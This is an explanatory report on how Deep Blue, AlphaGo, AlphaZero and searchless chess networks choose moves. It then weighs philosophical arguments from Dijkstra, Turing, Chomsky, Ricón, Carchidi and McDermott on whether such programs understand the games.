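# Do machines that beat humans at chess and Go understand the games? The arguments, and the comparison with submarines that swim

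## How chess and Go programs choose their moves

Programmers have worked on computer chess since the late 1940s, and for decades many hoped to learn something about human thought by building a machine that played well. In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of his generation.

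People still disagree about whether such programs understand the games, whether they count as players, and whether winning matters to them. Some philosophers and programmers think strong play is itself a way of understanding. Others object that the machine handles symbols that mean nothing to it, or that nobody can play a game without caring how it ends. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra compared asking whether machines think to asking whether submarines swim. All these arguments rest on claims about what a program does between moves, so this report begins with how the programs work.

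### The two games

In chess, White and Black each start with sixteen pieces on a board of 64 squares and take turns moving. Each kind of piece moves in its own way and captures an enemy piece by landing on its square. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the opposing king so that no legal move can save it. Many games between strong players end in a draw.

Go looks simpler. Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid, and the stones never move afterwards. The aim is to control more of the board. Under Chinese rules, each player counts their stones on the board plus the empty intersections that only their stones surround. White gets a few extra points for going second, and the higher total wins.

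In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is captured and comes off the board. A group is alive if the opponent can never capture it, and the usual way to make it safe is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, but the usual rules forbid placing a stone in either one while the other is open, because that stone would have no liberties. A group that can neither make two eyes nor escape by capturing enemy stones is dead even while it is still on the board, except in certain standoffs where whichever side moves first would lose its stones.

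### Deep Blue: search and evaluation

Neither game has dice or hidden cards, so in principle a player could find the best move in any position by working through every continuation to the end. Game-tree search means working through possible moves, replies and further replies before choosing a move. The full tree is too large to search. *The Last Human Champion?*, Chabris's account of Kasparov's first match against Deep Blue in 1996, puts the average number of possible moves in a chess position at 30 to 40. If there are 35 moves in each position, there are 1,225 possible sequences after one move by each side, about 1.8 billion after three moves each and more than 2 trillion after four. Claude Shannon, the American engineer who laid out the theory of chess programs in 1950, estimated that there were about 10^120 different games of 40 moves.

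A program therefore stops after some number of moves and applies an evaluation function, a rule that scores how good the position is for one side. The search then carries these scores back up the tree. Suppose White has two moves to choose from. After the first, Black's replies lead to positions worth +3 and −1 to White; after the second, they lead to +1 and +0.5. Black will choose whatever is worst for White, so the first move is worth −1 and the second +0.5, and the program plays the second. This procedure is called minimax. If the program has already found that the second move guarantees +0.5, it can drop the first as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, because Black's other replies can't make that move any better for White. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, lets a program search up to about twice as deep in the same time, provided it tries the good moves first.

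For most of the history of computer chess, people wrote the evaluation function by hand. *Byte* magazine's report on the 1997 match, *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, gives the usual value of a bishop as three points. Other terms cover features such as the king's safety, the arrangement of the pawns and how freely the pieces can move. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, multiplied each feature of the position by a weight and added up the results. With invented numbers, an extra bishop (+3), an exposed king (−0.8) and healthier pawns (+0.3) would make +2.5. This sum is misleading in the middle of an exchange, when one side has just taken a piece and the other is about to take back, so the program first follows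 captures until the exchanges are over.

Deep Blue did most of this in hardware. The designers' slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processors, describe a supercomputer of 30 nodes, each with 16 chess chips, that examined an average of 200 million positions per second. At that rate, searching three moves by each side without any pruning would take about nine seconds, and searching four would take about three hours, so the shortcuts mattered as much as the speed. The designers set out to put every evaluation term from the chess books onto the chip, and to add terms for every known weakness of computers. Programs of this kind take their first moves from a stored collection called an opening book, and the grandmaster Joel Benjamin helped the IBM team choose Deep Blue's openings. Chabris likens using an opening book to the way Kasparov draws on his own memory of opening theory.

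Kasparov beat Deep Blue by 4 to 2 in 1996 but lost the 1997 rematch in New York by 3.5 to 2.5, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine* (2007). Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. In the second he offered a pawn as bait, expecting the computer to take it, as computers usually did. Deep Blue kept up its attack instead, and Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn, as people following on the internet showed the next day. After three draws, he blundered in the opening of the sixth game and resigned after 19 moves. Six games is a small sample, and a mistaken resignation and an opening blunder account for both of Deep Blue's wins. The result is therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player in 1997, though later engines were clearly better than the best humans.

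### AlphaGo and the two networks

The same method failed in Go. All the stones are alike, so a program can't count material as it does in chess, and a stone's value may depend on whether its group lives or dies fifty moves later. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody managed to write rules of thumb that judged Go positions well, so programs had to learn how to judge them from games.

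AlphaGo used neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with adjustable numbers, called weights, that training tunes on examples. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, so the search can skip most of the board's 361 points. A value network estimates the expected result of the game from a position, so the search can stop long before the end. The policy network first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved through self-play, or playing games against itself. The value network learned to predict who would win such games. A version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by 4 games to 1. People now remember the match mostly for move 37 of the second game.

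In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. It was given only the rules and started from random play. For each position, a single network computes both a probability for every move and a value between −1 (certain loss) and +1 (certain win).

Its search does not go through every line to a fixed depth. It grows the tree by one position at a time, and at each step down the tree it picks the move with the highest score by this rule:

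score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached after the move, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried the move, and "total visits" is the number of tries for all the moves in that position. The constant c sets how much weight exploration gets. The second part of the score is a bonus that grows with the network's probability for the move and shrinks as the search tries that move more often.

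Take a position with two candidate moves and 100 visits so far, and let c be 1. All the figures here are invented.

| | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A, after 100 visits | 0.20 | 0.70 | 89 | 0.078 | 0.278 |
| Move B, after 100 visits | 0.10 | 0.30 | 11 | 0.250 | 0.350 |
| Move A, after 106 visits | 0.20 | 0.70 | 89 | 0.080 | 0.280 |
| Move B, after 106 visits | 0.10 | 0.30 | 17 | 0.172 | 0.272 |

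Move A looks better on both counts, but the search tries B next because it has hardly examined B. If six more tries leave B's average value at 0.10, the bonus shrinks enough for the search to return to A. If those tries instead find good positions for B, its average rises and the search keeps trying B. When the time is up, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, AlphaGo Zero ran this cycle 1,600 times for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

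The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose unaided, and the training method exploits that. After each game of self-play, the program adjusts the network's weights to make the following quantity smaller:

(z − v)² − Σ π × log p + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the result of the game (+1 or −1) and v is the value that the network predicted. A prediction of 0.4 gives a squared error of 0.36 if the player goes on to win and 1.96 if the player loses. The middle term compares p, the network's probabilities, with π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move. If the network gave move A a probability of 0.70 and the search gave it 75 per cent of its visits, training moves the probability towards 0.75. The better network then guides a better search, whose results become the next target. Winning enters the training only as the number z, which matters for the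 later question of whether such a program can want to win.

After three days of this and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, after 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185, against 3,739 for that earlier version. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win, and a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of the time. With the search switched off, so that it played the move with the highest probability, the larger network was rated 3,055, a little below the first AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion in 2015. Looking ahead therefore accounted for most of the gap between good professional play and play far beyond any professional.

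Silver and colleagues describe the program's progress much as a Go teacher might describe a student's. After three hours it tried greedily to capture stones, as beginners do. By 19 hours its games showed a grasp of territory and of living and dead groups. The researchers write of "a sophisticated understanding of Go concepts", but they also report that the program was slow to master ladders, long zigzag capturing sequences that human players learn in their first lessons.

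### AlphaZero and the return to chess

AlphaZero applied almost the same method to Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, with a separate network for each. In chess it overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on some 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, and then won a 100-game match against it with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The margin may overstate AlphaZero's advantage, because the match conditions were unfavourable to Stockfish: a fixed minute for every move, and one gigabyte of memory for its table of positions already examined. The difference in method is more certain. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million.

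AlphaZero's developers called its selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach", and the comparison has some merit. In 1938 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud over positions from tournament games. Hoekenga reports that masters and grandmasters considered better possibilities than the players just below them, but not more of them. Still, AlphaZero searches 80 thousand positions a second, far more than a person can, and it played 44 million games of chess against itself to learn which moves to look at.

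### Strong chess with no search

A network can also play chess well without searching during the game. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish rate every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion ratings. They trained a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) with 270 million weights to predict those ratings. To play, the network rates each legal move and picks the one with the highest rating, without working out how the opponent might reply.

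In fast games on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895 against people, which the authors call grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs was only 2299, so the label applies mainly to fast games against people. The network also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33 per cent of the puzzles started from a position in its training data, so memory alone can't explain the result. Its training still depended on a great deal of search, because Stockfish's evaluations of positions would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. In the same tests, adding search to AlphaZero's policy network raised its rating from 1777 to 2470.

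Networks that play without search have since improved. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. On its own, this network plays at grandmaster level.

The strongest chess engines still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, a standard list of chess programs rated Stockfish, which now evaluates positions with a small neural network, at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444. Kasparov's highest rating was 2851. The engine ratings come from games between engines, so the two scales do not match exactly, but a gap of 800 points would mean an expected score of about 99 per cent for the machine.

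### What people mean by understanding a game

At the time of the 1996 match, Kasparov said that Deep Blue's enormous search had turned "quantity into quality" and given it some of what people achieve by intuition. Benjamin, who had spent months preparing the machine, said that it "still doesn't play chess that well". These views may be compatible, because people mean at least five different things by understanding a game, and a player can have some of them without the others. For example, a child who loves chess and can explain the rules may still lose every game.

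The plainest sense of understanding a game is being able to play it well from any position, including ones that never come up in ordinary games. Only the results count in this sense, not how the player arrives at the move.

Others think that understanding a game requires an inner model of it, not just a list of answers. Chess programmers have built tablebases, which store the exact result of every position with up to a certain number of pieces. A program that looks up its moves in a tablebase plays those endings perfectly. Many people would hesitate to call that understanding, because nothing in the table connects one position with the next.

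A third proposed requirement for understanding is knowing what the symbols stand for. AlphaZero's network receives the board as grids of ones and zeros, one grid for each kind of piece. A human player knows that a knight is a piece in a game and that people play games against one another.

Human players also care about the result. When Kasparov lost the last game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue, he shook his head and stormed away from the table. IBM's engineers had something to celebrate, but the machine did not.

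Someone who understands a game can usually explain a move and apply the lesson to other positions, perhaps to other games. IBM gave Kasparov the printouts of Deep Blue's analysis the day after the match, and he complained that they listed the lines it had considered but not why it chose one. AlphaZero's shogi network started from random weights, so it used nothing that the chess network had learned.

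## The view that the question is only about words, as with submarines and swimming

"Understanding" is used in at least five senses, and some people conclude that the dispute is about language rather than the machines. On this verbal view, whether machines think or understand is a choice about how to use words, and people could end the argument by making the choice. Both sides can agree that a program searched a certain number of positions, gave each one a value and chose its move accordingly. If they still disagree about whether it understands the game, they may disagree only about how to use a word. The best-known expression of the view compares the question to whether submarines swim, and comes from a speech about something else.

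### Dijkstra's remark and its setting

In November 1984, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra gave a keynote address, *The threats to computing science* (Dijkstra, 1984), at a regional computing conference in Austin, Texas. He complained that the founders of the field had confused everybody about what the field was. John von Neumann, who helped design the first computers, had compared them with brains in analogies wild enough for "a medieval thinker", and Alan Turing had looked for criteria to settle whether machines can think. Dijkstra called Turing's question "about as relevant as the question of whether Submarines Can Swim".

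Dijkstra then moved on to other sources of confusion. Early computers mostly did numerical calculations, so people thought they were only for numerical mathematicians. They also broke down so often that keeping them running became the main concern. Dijkstra thought computing scientists should instead work on how to design complicated mechanisms without getting lost in them, and whether a machine thinks had no bearing on that problem.

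The rest of Dijkstra's 1984 talk is sceptical of the claims made for computers, though readers who know only the sentence about submarines may take it as a defence of machines against pedants. He said that the alchemists had hoped for an elixir of eternal youth and a stone that makes gold, and that people transfer these hopes to each new science, most recently computing. The "fundamental dogma" of the resulting euphoria was that "whatever we can do, machines can do it better and cheaper". His evidence against it came from everyday experience. That June he had tried to order a telephone for September, and the clerk had refused because the computer would drop the order after 30 days. The worst manuscripts he refereed always came from word processors. He also mocked a company that advertised "Thought Processors".

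Four years later he attacked the habit of describing programs as if they were people. *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (Dijkstra, 1988) treats the computer as what he called a radical novelty, something so unlike past experience that comparing it with familiar things does more harm than good. He had heard people speak of programs "wanting things, knowing things, expecting things, believing things", and said that confusion had followed every time. He suggested that university departments fine undergraduates a quarter for talking this way, graduate students two quarters and faculty five dollars. In *Computing Science*, a talk at the end of the century, he called the habit "a symptom of professional immaturity".

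Dijkstra's reason was technical. Someone who pictures a program as a person tends to follow it through time, step by step, and a program can run in far too many ways for anyone to follow them all. He illustrated the alternative with a board of 64 squares that is missing two opposite corners. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the remaining 62. One could try every arrangement, but colouring the squares like a chessboard gives the answer without doing so. Each domino covers one white and one black square, while the missing corners are the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Dijkstra wanted people to reason about programs in the same way, from the text, without imagining what the machine is doing.

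All this makes Dijkstra awkward to cite for the view that the question is only about words. Fining people for saying that a program knows something makes sense only if the wording matters. He thought it did, and that most of his colleagues chose their words badly.

Dijkstra returned to the submarine comparison in a later essay, which van Tuyl (2012) translated as *How unimportant it is whether submarines can swim*. The editors of a little-known magazine had asked him for an article on whether computers can think. He declined, saying that the topic was as unimportant as whether submarines can swim. The editor, a sociologist, replied that he found the submarine question very interesting too.

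Most people now encounter the remark in another form, which says the question about computers is "no more interesting than" the question about submarines. This version appears in *Memorable Quotes from Edsger Dijkstra (1930-2002)* and in the Quotations Page's *Quotations by Author*, which lists it and the 1984 sentence as separate remarks. *Interesting Quotes* has a third version, which says the one question is "just like" the other. Neither of these wordings appears in the 1984 talk, and their origin is unclear. Some people doubt that the idea was Dijkstra's. Shortly after his death, a mailing-list post, *on subs and witticism* (palma, 2002), credited it to the linguist Noam Chomsky but offered no evidence. Chomsky did make the comparison in print, twelve years after Dijkstra's talk.

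The popular wording makes a bigger claim than the original. In 1984 Dijkstra was talking about what computing scientists should study, and a question can be irrelevant to their work but still interest other people. A philosopher could accept everything he said there and still ask whether machines think.

### Turing's replacement question and his prediction

Dijkstra was a little unfair to Turing, who had his own doubts about the question. Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking "Can machines think?" and considered starting with definitions of "machine" and "think". But if the meaning of these words lay in how people commonly use them, a survey "such as a Gallup poll" would answer the question. He thought that absurd, so he replaced the question with another.

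The new question concerns a party game for three. A man and a woman sit in one room and an interrogator sits in another. They communicate by teleprinter so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The interrogator asks questions to work out which of the two is the woman, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The advantage of this question was that people could answer it by playing the game. Turing did not offer it as a definition of thinking, since a machine might think and still be bad at passing for a person.

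Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". This has come true for the verb "play", since hardly anyone outside philosophy objects to saying that a computer plays chess. "Think" and "understand" have been more disputed. Newspapers and researchers used such words freely, but AlphaGo Zero's developers could expect to be contradicted when they credited it with understanding. Carchidi (2022) contradicts them in *Do submarines swim?*, discussed below.

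People who hold the verbal view often cite Turing in support, because he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss. But he also rejected the idea of answering it with a poll, which counts against that reading, since a poll would be sensible if the question were only about how people use a word. He also expected educated opinion to change along with the use of words, which suggests he thought people would come to believe something new about machines, not merely talk differently.

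### Chomsky: "decision, not fact"

Chomsky's *Powers and Prospects* (1996) contains the fullest statement of the verbal view, in a chapter based on a lecture he gave in Sydney in January 1995, a year before Kasparov first played Deep Blue. Chomsky was responding to people who proposed a variant of Turing's game to find out whether a computer can play chess or understand Chinese. In this test, a jury watches the performance, and the question is whether the jurors take it for a person's. Supporters said that a computer that fooled the jury really was playing chess, while critics said that it might not be. Chomsky thought that neither side had asked a serious question.

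Chomsky wrote that whether a computer is playing chess is like whether aeroplanes can fly or robots can murder. These are matters of "decision, not fact", and the decision is whether to stretch an ordinary word to cover a new case. English speakers have stretched "fly" to cover aeroplanes but haven't stretched "swim" to cover submarines. They could even say that people fly, since an Olympic long jumper travels about a tenth as far through the air as the best chicken, according to what Chomsky had heard. On this view, someone's mistaking a submarine for a whale is no evidence about whether submarines swim, because there is no fact to discover.

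This view rests on Chomsky's theory of words, which holds that a word gives people a way of looking at things, shaped by human interests, and need not pick out any definite thing in the world. If fire destroys London and people rebuild it somewhere else, it can still be London, but if a tornado destroys your house and you rebuild it elsewhere, it is a different house. The difference comes from what people use the words for, so inspecting the bricks would not reveal it. If even "house" and "city" depend on human interests in this way, it would be surprising if "play chess" came with a rule for machines that nobody had imagined when the phrase came into use.

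Chomsky does not think all questions about minds are verbal. In the same chapter he praises the followers of the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, who devised experiments to tell whether another creature has a mind. He compares those experiments to a litmus test for acid, because they were meant to detect a real property. He also approves of machines built to explain something. Jacques de Vaucanson, an eighteenth-century inventor, made a clockwork duck to model how ducks digest, not to fool an audience, and Chomsky regards that as ordinary science.

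This explains his low opinion of chess computers. He says a program that beats a grandmaster is about as interesting as a bulldozer that wins the Olympic weightlifting. The comparison is fair if the aim is to learn how people play. A program that chose which moves to consider the way de Groot's masters did might help with that, but Deep Blue's enormous search could not. The comparison is less apt as a comment on the machine itself. It is obvious why a bulldozer lifts more than a person does, but it took a good deal of research to learn what playing Go well requires.

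One of Chomsky's own examples, whether a robot can murder, also causes trouble for him because it does not look like the question of whether an aeroplane can fly. Courts distinguish murder from accidental killing by what the killer intended, so a court judging a robot would want to know whether it had intentions at all. That question may have no clear answer either, but calling the killing murder would not give the robot an intention. A jury that suspected it had none would have a reason not to call it murder.

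### Three claims in one comparison

People use the submarine comparison to support three claims, and often slide from one to another. The first is the verbal view, that the answer is a choice of words. The second is that the answer doesn't matter to engineers, and the third is that a machine can do a job as well as a person, or better, by a completely different process. Someone can accept any of these and reject the others. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, for instance, used a comparison with aeroplanes to argue that Deep Blue really does think, which treats the question as more than a choice of words.

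The claim about engineering fits much of what the builders of game programs did. Deep Blue's designers worried about chip speed and evaluation terms. The formula that guides AlphaGo Zero's training has no term for understanding. Shipbuilders can likewise work out how fast a submarine will go at a given depth without deciding whether it swims.

However, engineers do care about some of what people mean by understanding. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, checked whether memory alone could explain how well their searchless chess network solved puzzles. Loosely put, they were asking whether the network understood chess or had just memorised the answers, and the result affected what the network was good for. The claim that engineers need not care is therefore safest for senses of understanding that do not affect how the program plays. If a machine could play equally well with or without any conscious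 experience of the game, someone who only wanted strong chess would not need to know whether it had any.

Dijkstra firmly believed that machines could do the job by means other than human reasoning. In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* he distinguished between imitating human reasoning and providing an alternative to it, and added that "alternatives are allowed to be better". He thought it silly to use machines to mimic the human mind when they could mimic something better. He quoted the mathematician Herbert Robbins as saying that people will never do mathematics much better than they do now, just as nobody will ever run 100 metres in five seconds, and replied that somebody in a hurry doesn't have to run.

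Dijkstra next complained that Robbins would refuse to call the alternative "doing mathematics", and so adjusted his definitions to keep the novelty out. Dijkstra objects to this verbal decision because it hides the arrival of a new method. Defenders of machine understanding make a similar objection to people who refuse to say that AlphaZero understands.

### What other languages do with submarines

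If the answer is a choice of words, speakers of different languages should be able to choose differently without disagreeing about what any boat does, and with swimming they do. English speakers say that people and fish swim, logs float and ships sail. They kept "sail" when steam engines replaced the sails, which required no discovery about steamships. In Dijkstra's native Dutch, a person *zwemt* but a submarine *vaart*, the verb for travelling by boat. German *schwimmen* covers both a swimmer's strokes and the floating of a cork. Russian uses *plavat'* for children, fish and ships, so a Russian can say that a submarine swims without sounding odd, although Russian sailors insist that ships "walk". All four languages use the same verb for the flight of aeroplanes and birds.

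So Russian speakers say that a submarine swims and English speakers don't, and no naval architect could say which usage is correct. The verbal view therefore passes the test for swimming. Individual speakers still can't choose for themselves, since someone who says in English that a submarine swam to Norway has made a small mistake, which they could correct by checking a dictionary. Chomsky's "decision" must be one that a community of speakers makes over time, mostly without noticing.

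The test works well for submarines because the speakers agree on so much. A Russian and an Englishwoman can agree that the propeller pushes water backwards, that the boat sinks when its tanks take in water, and so on for everything else it does, so the choice of verb adds no information. To apply the result to chess programs, one would have to show that people who disagree about the word "understand" also agree about everything else. Two objections to the verbal view are based on the claim that they do not.

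### Ricón: some definitions leave a fact to find

In *All aboard the Turing Submarine*, on his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón accepts that whether submarines swim is only a question about words. Swimming usually means moving through water by moving parts of one's body. People could debate whether a propeller is part of a body, he says, but everyone knows what parts the submarine has and that it moves, and concepts are only a convenient way of grouping such facts.

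Ricón argues that thinking is different from swimming. If a machine passed Turing's test, some people would say that it thinks, because it does whatever a thinking person would do. Others would say that it merely parrots answers without knowing what it is doing. If "thinking" includes understanding what one is doing, or being conscious of it, then he says the two camps disagree about a property that the machine has, lacks or has to some degree. They may have no way of finding out which camp is right, but agreeing on how to use the word wouldn't settle the question.

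A supporter of the verbal view can reply that Ricón's argument still depends on a choice about words, because somebody had to decide to include consciousness in the definition of thinking, and a person who leaves it out is making no mistake. This is true, but it concedes the main point. Once people have chosen which property to call "understanding", whether a machine has that property is a question of fact, just as a room stays the same size whether people measure it in feet or metres. Likewise, it is a fact about submarines that they swim if swimming means moving through water under one's own power, and that they don't if it means doing so with limbs or fins.

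Ricón's argument is more convincing for some properties than for others. He groups together consciousness, understanding, and not parroting answers from a database. Anyone with access to a program can check whether it takes its answers from a database. A program that reads its moves from an endgame tablebase does, while AlphaZero does not. There is no agreed test for whether a program is conscious, however, and a determined opponent could say that this question is as empty as the one about submarines. The argument therefore shows that the question has a factual answer in some senses of "understand", though not necessarily all, which is enough to defeat the claim that it is only about words.

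Ricón accepts that an engineer can ignore consciousness if the machine doesn't need it to behave as required. He thinks consciousness may be the most interesting question there is for a philosopher. Dijkstra's 1984 sentence, read literally, is compatible with both opinions, but the popular version contradicts the second.

### What the word leads people to expect

People use the word "understand" to predict behavior, which makes it different from "swim" when applied to submarines. Russian speakers say that submarines swim, but they don't expect a submarine to get tired as a human swimmer would.

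When a Go teacher says a pupil understands ladders, which are long zigzag captures, the listener will expect the pupil to read a ladder correctly anywhere on the board and to notice when a stone farther along would let the chased group escape. The listener will also expect the pupil to be able to explain why running is otherwise hopeless. In people these abilities tend to come together, so one word can stand for all of them. If someone says the same of a program and the listener draws the same conclusions, some may be true and others false, and the false ones could harm anyone who relies on them.

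The obvious answer is to drop the word "understands" and test the predictions one at a time, such as whether the program reads ladders in every corner, plays well from positions that never come up in ordinary games, and can explain a move. On the verbal view, once all the results are in, saying that the program "understands" adds no information. This seems right for a system that people have tested completely, and the submarine is at least close to being one.

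Saying that a trained network understands Go can change how people expect it to play, whereas saying that a submarine swims doesn't change how anyone expects it to move. The network's developers can read every weight and repeat every multiplication, but they still can't tell from the numbers how it will play in a kind of position that nobody has tried. They have to generalise from the positions they have seen. "It understands ladders" and "it has only learned the usual cases" are rival generalisations that predict different moves, so one of them can turn out to be wrong. Both sides may agree about each calculation inside the program and still disagree about how it will play in future games. Deep Blue left less room for such disagreement because people had chosen its evaluation terms, though even its designers could not foresee all its moves.

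Facts about a thing can also make one word for it a better choice than another. English speakers once counted whales as fish, and no law of nature required them to stop; it was a decision, in Chomsky's sense. Yet somebody who knows that a whale is a mammal will expect it to breathe air and suckle its young, which would surprise somebody who thinks of it as an odd fish. Chomsky says that when usage changes in this way, speakers have replaced one word with another that has slightly different properties, and there is no fact about whether they were right to do so. He may be right that the old word was not false, but the new one groups together animals that have more in common, so anyone who wants to predict how whales behave has a good reason to prefer it. Studying AlphaZero can likewise help to show whether the word "understands" groups it with the things it most resembles.

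### Carchidi: seeing ourselves in AlphaGo

Carchidi takes his title and main ideas from Chomsky's side, but his conclusion is hard to reconcile with "decision, not fact". He asks why so many people described AlphaGo in human terms after it beat Lee Sedol. He thinks they had only vague ideas about human intelligence, and so were ready to find it in a machine.

The argument starts from what Chomsky calls methodological dualism, the habit of studying the mind by standards that nobody would apply to the rest of the body. No biologist supposes that a child learns to have an immune system, or that people could smell as well as dogs if they practised on enough scents. Yet many scholars assume that a child acquires language by learning alone. Carchidi, like Chomsky, thinks that most of it comes from an innate faculty. People who take the mind for granted in this way never notice what is peculiar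 about it, so they have no clear idea of what human-like intelligence would look like and mistake other things for it. They end up seeing human strategy in AlphaGo's moves and expecting the program's successors to match the human intellect.

He offers Kasparov as an example. Move 36 of the second game in 1997 baffled him because it felt like a move only a human could make. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee made a similar impression on spectators. Carchidi grants that the move seemed intelligent and innovative, but he compares this to the way the Sun seems to go round the Earth.

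Carchidi finds the same carelessness among AlphaGo Zero's developers, who wrote that their program had started as a blank slate. Drawing on the psychologist Gary Marcus, he points out that they had built in the tree search, the rules of Go, the board's symmetries, and a network design that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus concluded that these features were more specific to Go than anything humans are likely to be born with. This is a fair criticism of the phrase "blank slate", but a weaker one of the claim that the program learned its strategy, since neither the rules nor the symmetries show which moves are good.

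The explanation of why people see themselves in AlphaGo is harder to assess. Carchidi relies on other researchers' analyses of the press. One of these, by Curran, Sun and Hong, found that both Chinese and American newspapers used the match to discuss where the boundary between human and machine lies. Such studies show that journalists made the comparison, but not that a mistaken theory of the mind caused it, and none of them compared people who hold that theory with people who don't. There are simpler explanations. People scold cars and printers without any theory, and the programmers whom Dijkstra wanted to fine used words like "knows" and "wants" about code they had written themselves, probably because it was quicker.

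Carchidi's argument also assumes that people can be wrong about whether a machine is intelligent. He says they misidentify AI systems as intelligent in a human way and misinterpret AlphaGo's victories. If calling AlphaGo intelligent were only a decision about a word, nobody could misidentify anything. The two positions are compatible if we separate the everyday word from a more exact question. Chomsky thinks that "play chess" and "think" are too loose to settle anything about machines, but that the human mind has a definite structure that science can study. Whether AlphaGo works in anything like the same way is then a question of fact.

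A person who takes this position has given up the strong form of the view that the question is only about words. There may be no settled answer to whether everyday words like "understand" apply to chess programs, and an argument that relies only on those words can go on forever. But people can say which property they mean and then look for it. People on both sides of the debate have done this, though the two sides have different properties in mind.

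## The view that playing well is a way of understanding

People who think the programs understand chess and Go point mainly to how they play. They argue that a program that finds good moves in positions nobody prepared it for understands the game well enough to find them, and that how it works inside is no reason to deny this. Critics of Deep Blue did deny it for that reason in 1997, when they said that the program had beaten Kasparov by blind calculation.

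### McDermott: intelligence made of unintelligent parts

Three days after the match ended, McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, answered commentators who said that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it did not understand a chess position and only searched through millions of move sequences. The year before, he had told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best humans.

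He replies that a real explanation of intelligence must eventually reach parts that do something simple and aren't intelligent themselves. If someone says that a grandmaster finds good moves because a part of the brain recognises them, they still haven't explained how that part does it. In people the simple parts are presumably neurons, each carrying out hundreds of tiny operations a second. Any truly intelligent computer must also work through simple steps, so its calculations will look as unintelligent as Deep Blue's. If that ruled out intelligence in a computer, it would rule it out in people too.

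Critics could object that grandmasters plainly do not examine 200 million positions a second. McDermott replies that the usual evidence for this is that grandmasters aren't aware of doing so, but people are unaware of almost everything that goes on in their minds. He still suspects that grandmasters work differently from Deep Blue, perhaps by comparing the position with 10,000 others they have studied. The right one "just occurs to them", and everyone calls it insight. If a computer did the same, anyone could watch it make all 10,000 comparisons, and it would no longer look like insight, although the results would be the same.

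This is a good answer to the word "blind", but it doesn't show that Deep Blue is intelligent, since a pocket calculator is also made of unintelligent parts. To show that, McDermott also needs to claim that a process is intelligent if it gives essentially the same results as an intelligent one. Someone might reject this claim because a large enough table of stored answers could give the same results.

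He calls Deep Blue a "little bit" intelligent because it knows a great deal about one very narrow subject. He agrees with the critics that it is not intelligent in the full sense, because it can do nothing else. But he believes it does think about chess, and he compares denying this to denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

Chomsky used aeroplanes to show that people merely decide how broadly to apply a word. McDermott treats flying as something that birds and aeroplanes both achieve, by different means. His comparison depends on people agreeing about what the achievement is. They agree about flying, since anyone can see whether a thing stays up. But some people regard thinking as whatever produces good moves, and others as a particular way of producing them, and the comparison with aeroplanes doesn't show which of them is right.

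McDermott also points out that a chess master can read a log of Deep Blue's calculations, so the machine and the master "speak the same language". He thinks IBM withheld the logs from Kasparov during the match for the same reason that Kasparov would not have wanted a microphone in the hotel room where he discussed strategy. But Kasparov did not learn from the printouts why the machine had chosen one line over another, so the language they share may be limited.

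### Brute force in both players

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in *Higher Games* (2007), an essay for MIT Technology Review. He argued that Deep Blue's method was partly like Kasparov's. Neither player could examine every continuation, so both took calculated risks about which to skip. Deep Blue got much of its knowledge from its designers, just as Kasparov got much of his from coaches, books and earlier players. Dennett thought that saying Kasparov used intuition explains nothing, because it means only that Kasparov does not know how his good moves come to him.

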